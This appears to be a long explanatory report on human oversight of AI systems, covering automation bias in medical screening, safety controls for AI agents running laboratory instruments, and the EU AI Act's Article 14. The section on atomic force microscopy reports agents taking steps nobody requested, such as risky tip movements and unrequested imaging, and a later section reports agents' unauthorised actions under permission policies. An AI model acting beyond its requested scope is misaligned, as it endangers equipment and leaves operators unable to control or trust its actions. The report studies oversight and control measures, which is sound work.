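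The trial tested the whole procedure at once, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the risk-based routing. The marks, or the instruction to recall most women in the riskiest 1%, may have contributed more. The trial also took place at a single reading unit with mostly experienced radiologists, one AI system and one make of mammography machine.

Low-scoring cancers remain a weak point. In the earlier studies, only about 45% of interval cancers had received the highest score. Most of the others would get a single reading by someone who knows that the AI's score was lower. The results of Alberdi and colleagues suggest that this knowledge could make readers less careful. Any such effect did not cancel the benefits in MASAI, but measuring it would have required hiding the scores from some of the radiologists.

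Changing the software can also change how a hospital needs to divide the work. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* found that a newer version of the AI gave its highest score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% with the older version. The share of interval cancers with that score hardly changed. A hospital that updates its software therefore has to recheck how many cancers fall below the threshold for a second reading.

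Other hospitals have kept both radiologists and added the AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which the radiologists did not see the AI's results. If the AI's risk score was above a set limit, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading. It doesn't reduce the number of readings, but it keeps the AI from influencing the radiologists' judgements, much like the blind second inspection that Bertović recommends.

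### Colonoscopy without the AI

Bainbridge warned that using an aid might leave people worse at working without it, even if it helps while it is running. Sánchez found only one study that measured this directly in medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a comparison of colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspected growths on the live video, which helps doctors find adenomas while it is on. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

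Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

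This result does not establish that the doctors lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and had no comparison group at centres that never introduced it. Sánchez lists seasonal variation, changes in the mix of patients and other trends over time as possible explanations. Each period was short, and each doctor performed only 34 of these procedures on average after the AI arrived, too few to tell whose detection rate had really fallen.

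Three months seems quick for experienced doctors to lose a skill they had built up over years. They may instead have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less thoroughly when the AI was off. If so, their detection rate might recover soon after they stopped using the AI. The study did not follow them long enough to find out, and it did not record how they searched.

Even if the AI caused the whole fall, patients could still benefit as long as it stays on, because the gains in the two trials were larger than the loss here. The loss would matter when the equipment is unavailable, and possibly for growths the AI fails to mark, though the study did not test the doctors on those. Hospitals could learn more by having doctors work without the AI on randomly chosen days, and comparing their detection rates over a year or more with those at centres that do not use it.

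Making a judgment before seeing the AI's reading did not improve accuracy with the heart sounds, but it may be worth trying as a way to preserve doctors' diagnostic skills. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that an independent assessment each time may help with this, though it makes the examination longer. This is easy to arrange for a recorded heart sound or a mammogram. During a colonoscopy, a doctor would have to search each stretch of bowel before turning on the AI's marks, and then search it again.

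## Laboratory instruments run by AI agents

An AI agent in a laboratory may decide what to measure next, whereas a colonoscopy aid marks spots in the part of the bowel the doctor is looking at. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at the University of Toronto in which an agent chose and interpreted measurements on a chemical instrument, at one point working for more than eight hours without a message from a researcher.

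### The instrument and the experiment

The instrument combines liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry (LC-MS). A pump pushes a small sample through a narrow column, where compounds travel at different speeds and come out one after another. One detector records how strongly each compound absorbs light, and a mass spectrometer gives the molecules an electric charge and measures their mass relative to that charge. Each compound appears as a peak. The peak's timing and the measured mass help identify the compound, and the peak's area indicates the amount.

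The chemists needed an oxidant to turn p-toluidine into the azo dye 4,4'-dimethylazobenzene. The agent proposed comparing six oxidant systems at four doses each. With four control samples, that made 28 wells (small cups in a plastic plate). Chemists reviewed the design and filled the plate by hand.

They also added the same amount of another compound, acetanilide, to every well. Dividing the dye's peak by the acetanilide peak corrects for differences in dilution between wells. A missing acetanilide peak means the sample was not transferred properly. The agent flagged two wells as failed transfers, and the other 26 gave usable data.

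### From request to injection

The agent first drafts a set of limits, which the researcher approves or rejects. The limits cover the objective, the measurement method, the sample volume, the allowed wells and the maximum number of injections (one injection is one run of one sample). The researcher also has to switch on agent execution. The agent never commands the instrument directly, but it can then request injections within the limits without further approval, until the researcher withdraws permission.

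A program on the laboratory's server compares every request from the agent with the approved limits, and a database service confirms that the sample exists. A program on the instrument's own computer then checks that the method is on an approved list and that nobody else is using the instrument. If a check fails, the agent receives an error message with the reason.

During the experiment, the agent made 465 tool calls, which included reading files and analysing peaks as well as requesting injections. The software refused or deferred 12 of them:

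| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent kept repeating an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The agent tried to start a campaign that already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet enabled agent execution | 1 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

All 12 came in the first 52 minutes. The longest period without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

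Most of the refusals prevented wasted runs or collisions, and only one enforced a decision that belonged to the researcher. The agent never requested an unapproved method or more injections than the limit allowed, so the experiment did not test those two checks.

None of the checks establish whether a measurement is right. They also don't assess whether an experiment is hazardous, so Liu and colleagues describe them as operational rather than chemical. *APEXA* (2026), which describes agents that process X-ray data, notes that a well-formed series of tool calls can still produce a physically impossible result. The agent in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) runs a coating machine within limits that protect the machine but don't model the coating process. The researchers therefore judge each mirror separately, by measuring how well it reflects X-rays.

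### Three checks on the agent's readings

The Toronto researchers checked the agent's readings in three ways, which differ in how much they share with the agent:

| Check | What it shares with the agent | Errors it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Three chemists review the identification of the dye | The recorded data | Faulty reasoning about the data |
| The manufacturer's software measures the peaks | The recorded data | Faulty measurement of the peaks |
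| Chemists make the dye and run it through the instrument | The instrument and the method | Wrong identification, or a wrong conversion from peak to amount |

The chemists' review and the manufacturer's software are independent of the agent's reasoning, but they rely on the same data, so neither could expose a fault in the recording. Bertović recommends that a second inspector read the data blind, but the chemists knew the agent's proposed answer and judged whether the evidence fitted it.

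The agent and the manufacturer's software both identified potassium permanganate as by far the best oxidant. Both detected the dye in nine wells, where their peak measurements agreed to within 7.4%. In another nine wells, the agent reported small amounts of dye, but the software reported none because the peaks were below its threshold. The software therefore could not confirm or contradict the agent's weakest readings.

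Only the synthesised dye provided new data. As a reference standard, it matched the timing and mass signals of the peak the agent had identified. The researchers also used known amounts of it to convert peaks into yields. The best well had reached about 30% of the theoretical maximum. All but the two strongest wells fell below the lowest amount tested, so the researchers reported only a relative ranking for the rest.

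A mass reading alone would not have settled the identification. According to *Google научила ИИ определять молекулы по масс-спектрам с точностью 97%* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, a mass spectrum cannot distinguish some molecules that have the same atoms arranged differently. Chemists then need another technique, such as nuclear magnetic resonance. The Toronto researchers had stronger evidence because the synthesised dye gave them a match in timing as well as mass.

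Even this check can't reveal a mistake in filling the plate. As the dose of potassium permanganate doubled from well to well, the amount of dye, as a percentage of the best well, was 30, 78, 27 and 100. The dip at the third dose could be real chemistry or a pipetting error. The manufacturer's software also gave 27 for that well, but it measured the same peak, so the agreement doesn't rule out a pipetting error. The agent injected the second-dose well again, which tests the instrument's random error but can't detect a mistake made in filling the well. The chemists had prepared each condition only once, and preparing a second plate would have been the best way to tell whether the dip was real.

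### A changed limit and an unused emergency stop

About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record, outside the approval step. Liu and colleagues report this as a weakness of their design. The change did no harm, since the campaign used exactly 20 injections, but a limit protects the instrument only if every change to it goes through the same approval as the original limit.

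The researchers never used the emergency stop during the experiment. The stop blocks new requests and keeps the agent from resuming when results arrive, but it lets an injection already on the instrument finish. Letting it finish is acceptable for a run of about seven minutes on a tiny sample. An agent that controlled a heater or a reaction would need a stop that acts on the equipment itself, like the cut-out switches in an airliner.

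The instruction to measure every well also meant that the agent never had to decide which wells to skip. Liu and colleagues later tested how it would make that decision by replaying the recorded data through a simulator, which returned a well's data only when the agent asked for that well. The agent identified the best well in all 14 replays with a limit of eight or more injections. It typically measured that well at about the seventh injection, whereas choosing at random would take 14.5 injections on average.

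Random choice is a weak baseline, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Every permanganate well produced at least three times as much dye as any well with another oxidant. A chemist without AI could have found the best well in at most nine injections by testing one dose of each oxidant, then the other three doses of the best one. The study also covers only one plate and one language model, Claude Opus 5, so it can't show how the agent would do on a harder problem.

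The replays also suggest that a limit can change an agent's behaviour even when the agent never reaches it. When allowed 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, the agent worked through the wells in order and reached the best one on its 21st injection. This happened in only one replay, but a researcher who sets a generous limit to be safe may get a slower search.

### A benchmark for X-ray microscopes

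In *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, Johnson and Abshire (2026) examined whether a laboratory can know in advance if an agent can handle a particular job on an X-ray microscope. They recorded 1,949 runs of 105 agent configurations on 53 tests, which ranged from a single instrument action to a complete scan with analysis. The configurations differed in their language models, the number of cooperating agents and the background documents they could consult.

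Johnson and Abshire then trained a statistical model to predict which runs would pass. They scored it by ROC-AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.78 for new configurations on tests that were in its training data, but 0.55, barely better than guessing, for tests that were not.

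Even the 0.78 is less useful than it looks, because the best predictor of a pass was which test the agent was taking. Simple instrument actions nearly always worked and long workflows often failed, so someone could predict many of the results from the type of task alone.

The low score for unseen tests means that an agent's settings and its record on other tasks were a poor guide to whether it would pass a new one. A laboratory with a new kind of measurement therefore has to test the agent on that measurement, preferably using a sample with known true values. Despite the low score, the agents could succeed at new tasks. On five additional tasks with a real sample, successful runs included centring the sample, measuring its size, choosing the exposure and finding its internal defects.

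The sample for the five tasks was a 3D-printed plastic cube with five pores larger than a millimetre. Finding these pores in the scan (defect segmentation) was the least reliable step over three repeats. The agent wrote new code for this step each time, but used fixed, calibrated tools to move the microscope and calculate distances. Johnson and Abshire recommend turning any analysis that a laboratory repeats into a fixed tool.

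An operator's check also stays valid longer when the agent uses fixed tools. If a tool passes a test on a reference sample, the result still counts the next day, provided that nothing has drifted. Freshly written code is in effect a new instrument each time, and testing one version shows little about the next. An operator could ask the agent to run its new code on a reference scan before using it on an unknown sample. To pass, the code should have to find the right pores in the right places. In the benchmark, the agent only had to report the number five, which it could also reach by missing one pore and counting a speck of noise as a pore.

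Google reported a larger benefit from fixed tools in its own test of 100 known compounds. According to *Google научила ИИ определять молекулы по масс-спектрам с точностью 97%*, its Gemini models identified at most 4% of the compounds without special tools or internet access, and about 97% with ready-made tools for analysing spectra and searching chemical databases. These tools help less with a compound that no database contains, and a chemist then makes the final identification.

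Johnson and Abshire work for Carl Zeiss Research Microscopy Solutions, which paid for the study and belongs to the company that makes the microscopes. This is a reason to be cautious about the successful demonstrations, but less so about the failed predictions, which don't advertise the product. The newest language models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, are also older than the one used in Toronto, and newer models may write better analysis code.

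### Steps nobody requested

An earlier study, *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025), found that agents sometimes did more with an instrument than anyone asked. The study gave agents 100 tasks on a microscope that probes a surface with a fine tip on a flexible arm, called a cantilever. When told only to change the cantilever, an agent using GPT-4o also made potentially risky movements with the tip. In *The autonomous microscope*, a University of Jena article about the study, Körner gives the example of an agent that takes images when someone asked only for a calibration. Mandal and colleagues call this behaviour sleepwalking.

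In a study of four models, GPT-4o failed to follow instructions in 5.7% of its 300 attempts. All four models are now well out of date, so that figure is a poor estimate for current agents. Checking an agent's work is still difficult, because an agent can take an unrequested step and still produce the right result, and an operator who looks only at the final image would approve it.

A log of the agent's requests can reveal such steps. The Toronto system records every tool call with its inputs and results, and researchers can export the list. But even a complete log is useful only if a person or software checks it properly. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people who read a detailed list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. Software can more reliably compare each entry with a list of permitted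 actions and flag the exceptions for the operator to read.

A log must also separate what the agent reports from what happened. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) warns that an agent's memory of an approval, or its statement that it has finished, must not replace the record. The raised limit in Toronto showed a different problem, which was that a researcher could change the campaign without going through the approval step. Liu and colleagues want a future system to keep one log of sample preparation, instrument use, the agent's choices and human interventions.

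Blocking an action is safer than finding it in a log afterwards. Mandal and colleagues tried to prevent damage by withholding the documentation for critical operations, such as aligning the laser, from the agent. An agent might still produce the right command without the documentation. In the Toronto system, the instrument's own computer can reject such a command.

### Approving limits or approving each action

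Mandal and colleagues considered having a person review each risky action, but decided against it because the wait would slow down the experiments. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) instead let their laboratory agent read data freely but require the user's approval for every operation that changes something. They tested it only on simulated laboratories, where delays and damage matter little.

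In Toronto, having a researcher approve each injection would have added almost nothing. The agent submitted a well about every 39 minutes during the long unsupervised period, so the researcher would have had to stay available for more than eight hours. The researcher would have had no reason to refuse any request, because each would have been for an allowed well and an approved method, and every well was due to be measured. A mistaken request would also have wasted little sample, since an injection normally used 0.2 microlitres from a well holding up to about two millilitres.

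Frequent requests can also cause the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about software agents and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the action would do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from the AI company Anthropic which suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. If so, they still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving actions in advance to watching for problems.

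In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), rules that people set in advance blocked fewer of an AI agent's unauthorised actions than asking people about each action did. The agent handled simulated everyday tasks, and the rules could allow each type of action, forbid it or have the agent ask. Of the 148 unauthorised actions that went ahead under the rules, users had personally approved 133.

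The rules failed mainly because only 26 of 140 settled in advance whether the agent could act. The other 114 required it to ask the user, which postpones the decision to a moment when the user is busy with something else. For actions involving private data, a flat ban would have blocked every unauthorised action and no necessary one, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

The Toronto limits avoided this problem because they were lists and numbers that software could apply without human input. Such limits are easy to write for a plate of 28 wells and one fixed method, but much harder for an open-ended task, where the right action depends on circumstances nobody has foreseen.

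Having an operator approve individual actions makes sense when the actions are rare and hard to undo, and the operator has information that the software lacks. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends human confirmation for actions that cannot be undone, and an operator override at all times. The control system in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026), built for trapped-ion experiments, first runs the agent's code in a simulation and authorises it automatically if every operation stays within preset limits for each device. A person must approve sensitive operations. The platform in *Lightfall* (2026), which controls X-ray equipment, asks the operator to confirm high-stakes actions, while separate safety systems block unsafe commands from both agents and people.

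When an operator approves a plan in advance, one mistake in it can spoil a whole series of experiments. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, describes 384 automated experiments whose plan chemists had adjusted before the robots began. Chemists discovered only afterwards that two ingredients in nearly all of the experiments were incompatible.

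Asking the chemists to approve all 384 experiments one by one would probably not have helped, because they didn't yet know about the incompatibility. Running a small first batch and reviewing the results might have revealed the problem with far fewer experiments. Approved limits can include such a pause, so that the operator returns when there are new results to judge.

Oversight of an AI-driven instrument can include regular measurements of a reference sample. In *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job*, Vriza, Prince and colleagues (2025) had a person approve the agent's code before a laboratory robot ran it, but they note that instruments drift and still need regular calibration. A person can't detect drift by reading the code. If the agent had to measure a known sample after, say, every ten injections and stop when the result was outside a set range,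 drift would halt the experiment even with nobody watching. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested a campaign in which the agent pauses and alerts a person when a preset warning sign appears.

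## What European law asks of the person who checks

The chemists in Toronto chose how closely to supervise their agent, but the European Union (EU) will soon legally require human oversight of some AI systems. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk, and Article 14 deals with the people who check them.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online copy of the current text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider is the company that develops the system, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. An amendment in July 2026 changed which systems Article 14 covers and when it applies, but not its wording.

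### Which instruments count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act and needs an assessment by an outside body. Software that reads mammograms normally qualifies, since it is a medical device and most diagnostic software needs such an assessment. A system can also be high-risk because of a use listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, law enforcement or biometric identification.

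*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, narrowed the term "safety component". AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, automation or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A camera that rejects scratched pins because customers dislike scratches is therefore exempt. If the pins hold a car's brakes together, the exemption probably doesn't apply, but the camera stays in the factory and is not a component of the car.

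The camera might instead be a safety component of a machine. The amendment treats machinery differently from medical devices, although the National Law Review names them together in its summary of the new deadlines. Most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Similarly, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. A laboratory agent like the one in Toronto probably isn't high-risk on either ground.

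A provider can also decide that a system with a listed use is not high-risk, for example because it isn't meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that people may over-rely on a system that officially only supports them. No authority reviews the provider's decision before the system goes on sale.

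### When the rules apply

Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of the product. The European Union postponed the general starting date, originally 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Many instruments will be exempt for longer. A provider that sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A private clinic could buy mammogram software in 2030 that Article 14 does not cover. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. It will matter a lot which software updates count as significant changes, because a new version can change which cancers receive a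 low score.

It is also unsettled how much of Article 14 will apply to medical devices. The Commission can limit the Act's requirements when a product's own safety law gives equal protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply.

### The five clauses, applied to a mammogram reader

Suppose a hospital buys software that gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious areas, as in the Swedish trial. Article 14 requires the provider to enable the radiologists to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

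Clause (a) covers understanding the system's capacities and limitations, and monitoring it for anomalies. The provider's technical documentation must include the expected accuracy, overall and for specific groups of people. The radiologists would also benefit from knowing which kinds of cancer tend to get low scores, and how the software performs with their make of mammography machine. The hospital could detect drift with two methods that the clause doesn't mention. It could run the same set of mammograms with confirmed diagnoses through the software every month, and count how often radiologists disagree with its results.

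Clause (b) requires that radiologists be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Seeing the aid fail helped the Berlin students, whereas an on-screen reminder did not help Skitka's students. A provider that wanted to reduce the bias would therefore supply practice cases that include cancers its software had missed, although a warning in the manual would be the cheapest way to comply. The amendment has weakened the hospital's own duty to train staff, which is now only to support their "AI literacy" without guaranteeing any particular level.

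To interpret the output correctly, as clause (c) requires, a radiologist has to know what a score means. Most women with a score of 10 in the Swedish trial did not have cancer, so a radiologist who took a 10 for a near-certain cancer would recall far too many women. The clause also refers to interpretation tools, which can mislead. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

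Clause (d) gives the radiologist the power to disregard, override or reverse an output. If the score also determines how many people read the image, the radiologist must be able to request a second reading for a woman with a low score. Formal power alone is not enough. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. The EDPS reports that advisers could officially change the category, but they had heavy workloads, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

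Clause (e) requires a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". For mammogram software, the safe state is normal double reading. But the Swedish radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI, so switching it off would increase their readings by about 80%. A hospital that has cut its staff to match the lower workload can't keep the software off for long. Halting an automatic insulin pump could itself harm the patient, so the provider would have to design a safe fallback, such as a fixed dose.

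These clauses address most of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, but not the operator's motives. They also set no minimum share of errors the operator must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A hospital could pass a checklist even if its radiologists overruled the software at random.

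### Two people for one face

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, meaning software that identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum on the ground that it is disproportionate. Since police and border agencies are obvious users of such systems, the waiver could remove much of the protection.

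Two confirmations are worth much less if both people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their errors were independent, both would confirm only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. But the software searches for similar faces, so some false matches will be close lookalikes. If a fifth of the false matches are lookalikes that each person confirms 80% of the time, and each confirms only 5% of the rest, the individual error rate is still 20%. Both people now confirm

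0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05² ≈ 13%

of the false matches, more than three times as many.

The law gives little guidance on how to prevent this. Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. "Separately" could mean that one person reviews the other's decision, or that each decides without knowing what the other decided. The EDPS describes both arrangements and notes that keeping the decisions hidden reduces bias from the first judgement.

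At a minimum, the second person must judge without knowing the first person's answer, for the same reason that Bertović wants the second weld inspector to work without the first one's list. The deployer could also hide the software's confidence score and show each person several similar faces without marking the software's choice. None of this helps much if the photograph is too blurred to tell two people apart. The second person then needs independent evidence, such as an identity document, a fingerprint or proof that the suspect was elsewhere.

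### Can anyone enforce awareness?

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first EU legal provision to name a cognitive bias (automation bias). They doubt that authorities can easily enforce it, partly because it places the duty on the wrong party, or at least leaves out others who should share it. The provider controls the screen and the manual, but the hospital controls workload, working hours and training, which also affect the bias. Another article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this duty should include making those people aware of automation bias, although the article doesn't mention it.

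Proving a violation is even harder. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider must do more than inform people of automation bias, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, though a provider might claim otherwise. They suggest that automation bias, if it occurred, could be evidence that the provider or deployer had failed in its duty. But a single wrong decision rarely shows that the bias occurred. Taken at face value, the mammogram results of Alberdi and colleagues mean that the aid caused roughly a third of the misses among visible but unmarked cancers, but nobody could identify which misses it caused.

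Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials and the time stamps of decisions. Time stamps would show if a radiologist had approved each result within two seconds, but not if someone had looked at the evidence without taking it in, as some of the Berlin students did.

A court also needs to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software whose provider considers its results fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. If an employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, below the threshold, but people can still disagree about whether the selection was unfair. This problem is smaller for instruments, because a biopsy can confirm a cancer and a reference standard can reveal a false reading.

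The focus on automation bias could also lead a provider to protect itself by casting doubt on every output, which would encourage radiologists to reject correct ones. The needless recalls would burden the hospital and its patients.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases. They consider testing each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard", but expect lawmakers to find it too expensive to require for every high-risk system. Testing people who read images could be fairly cheap. Much as airports plant images of weapons, a hospital could add old mammograms to the normal reading list that show known cancers but have misleadingly low AI scores, and record how many the radiologists catch.

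Data protection law applies a different test, based on how much the person's decision depended on the software. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is an automated decision if it is decisive for the lender's final choice, even when a person officially makes that choice. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with Article 14 and still be making automated decisions under data protection law, which prohibits them unless an exception applies.

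### Does a human check excuse a bad system?

Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people mostly cannot do what oversight policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms. An agency can answer objections to its software by pointing to the employee who has the last word. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

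The EDPS report supports much of this argument. It lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight, each with an example:

| Mistaken assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions it was designed for | In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | A British symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
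| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists followed wrong grades for mammograms |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham often followed a score for the risk of reoffending |
| Operators have the authority to decide | Advisers to the UK exam regulator could not change its grading algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | Pilots struggled with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX |
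| Operators have suitable means to override | Polish employment advisers seldom had the time or support |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians followed wrong advice about antidepressants |
| Oversight can make up for a poor system | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe treatments |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police lacked training to interpret a violence-risk score |
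| Operators are able to do it | A safety driver was watching a television show when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Australian welfare staff with volume targets sent out debt notices without proper review |

The examples vary in quality. The account of Watson relies on a blog post. The report also attributes the 737 MAX crashes partly to overreliance and to pilots' hesitation in overriding MCAS, but the crew near Jakarta countered it repeatedly. Most of the other cases concern decisions about people rather than measurements, and EDPS stresses that overseeing a purely technical system is a different task.

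Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this raises questions about whether the officers exercised their own judgement. But if the system was right 95% of the time, officers who caught every error and made none of their own would also have agreed with it in 95% of cases. An auditor therefore can't rely on the agreement rate alone and has to know which recommendations were wrong.

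The best defence of Article 14 is that it combines the operator's oversight with other safeguards. It directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management, training data and accuracy. The EDPS likewise treats oversight as one of several complementary safeguards, and calls for public review before deployment and bans on systems that violate fundamental rights.

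Article 14 also obliges providers to supply things an operator can't obtain alone. A radiologist can't work out a system's error rates from one shift's images, or add an off switch to someone else's software. Green's objection remains strong where an organisation uses the human check to justify a system that performs badly. It is weaker where the system has already done well in a trial of the whole procedure, including the people, as in Sweden.

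### A draft rule for medicine factories

Regulators have considered a more measurable approach for factories that make medicines. From July to October 2025, the European Commission consulted on Annex 22, a proposed addition to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice. The consultation draft is not binding, and any final version may differ.

The draft covers AI models in critical applications, such as a camera that inspects vials for cracks. It permits only models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input, which excludes the language models behind laboratory agents. The manufacturer has to test the model on data kept separate from its training data. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to find out how well its human inspectors performed. Once the model is in use, the manufacturer has to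 monitor its performance and check that new inputs still resemble the test data.

If a manufacturer tests a model less thoroughly because a human reviewer makes the final decision, the draft requires it to monitor the reviewer's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual task. The manufacturer must also keep records of the reviews, and for a critical process the reviewer may have to check every output.

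This is more concrete than a duty to enable awareness, because a manufacturer can measure an inspector's performance with vials known to be cracked. But the draft also lets the manufacturer replace some testing of the model with human review, which is risky if the reviewer tends to miss the same cracks as the camera. An inspector's consistency is not enough either, because someone who approves every vial is also consistent.
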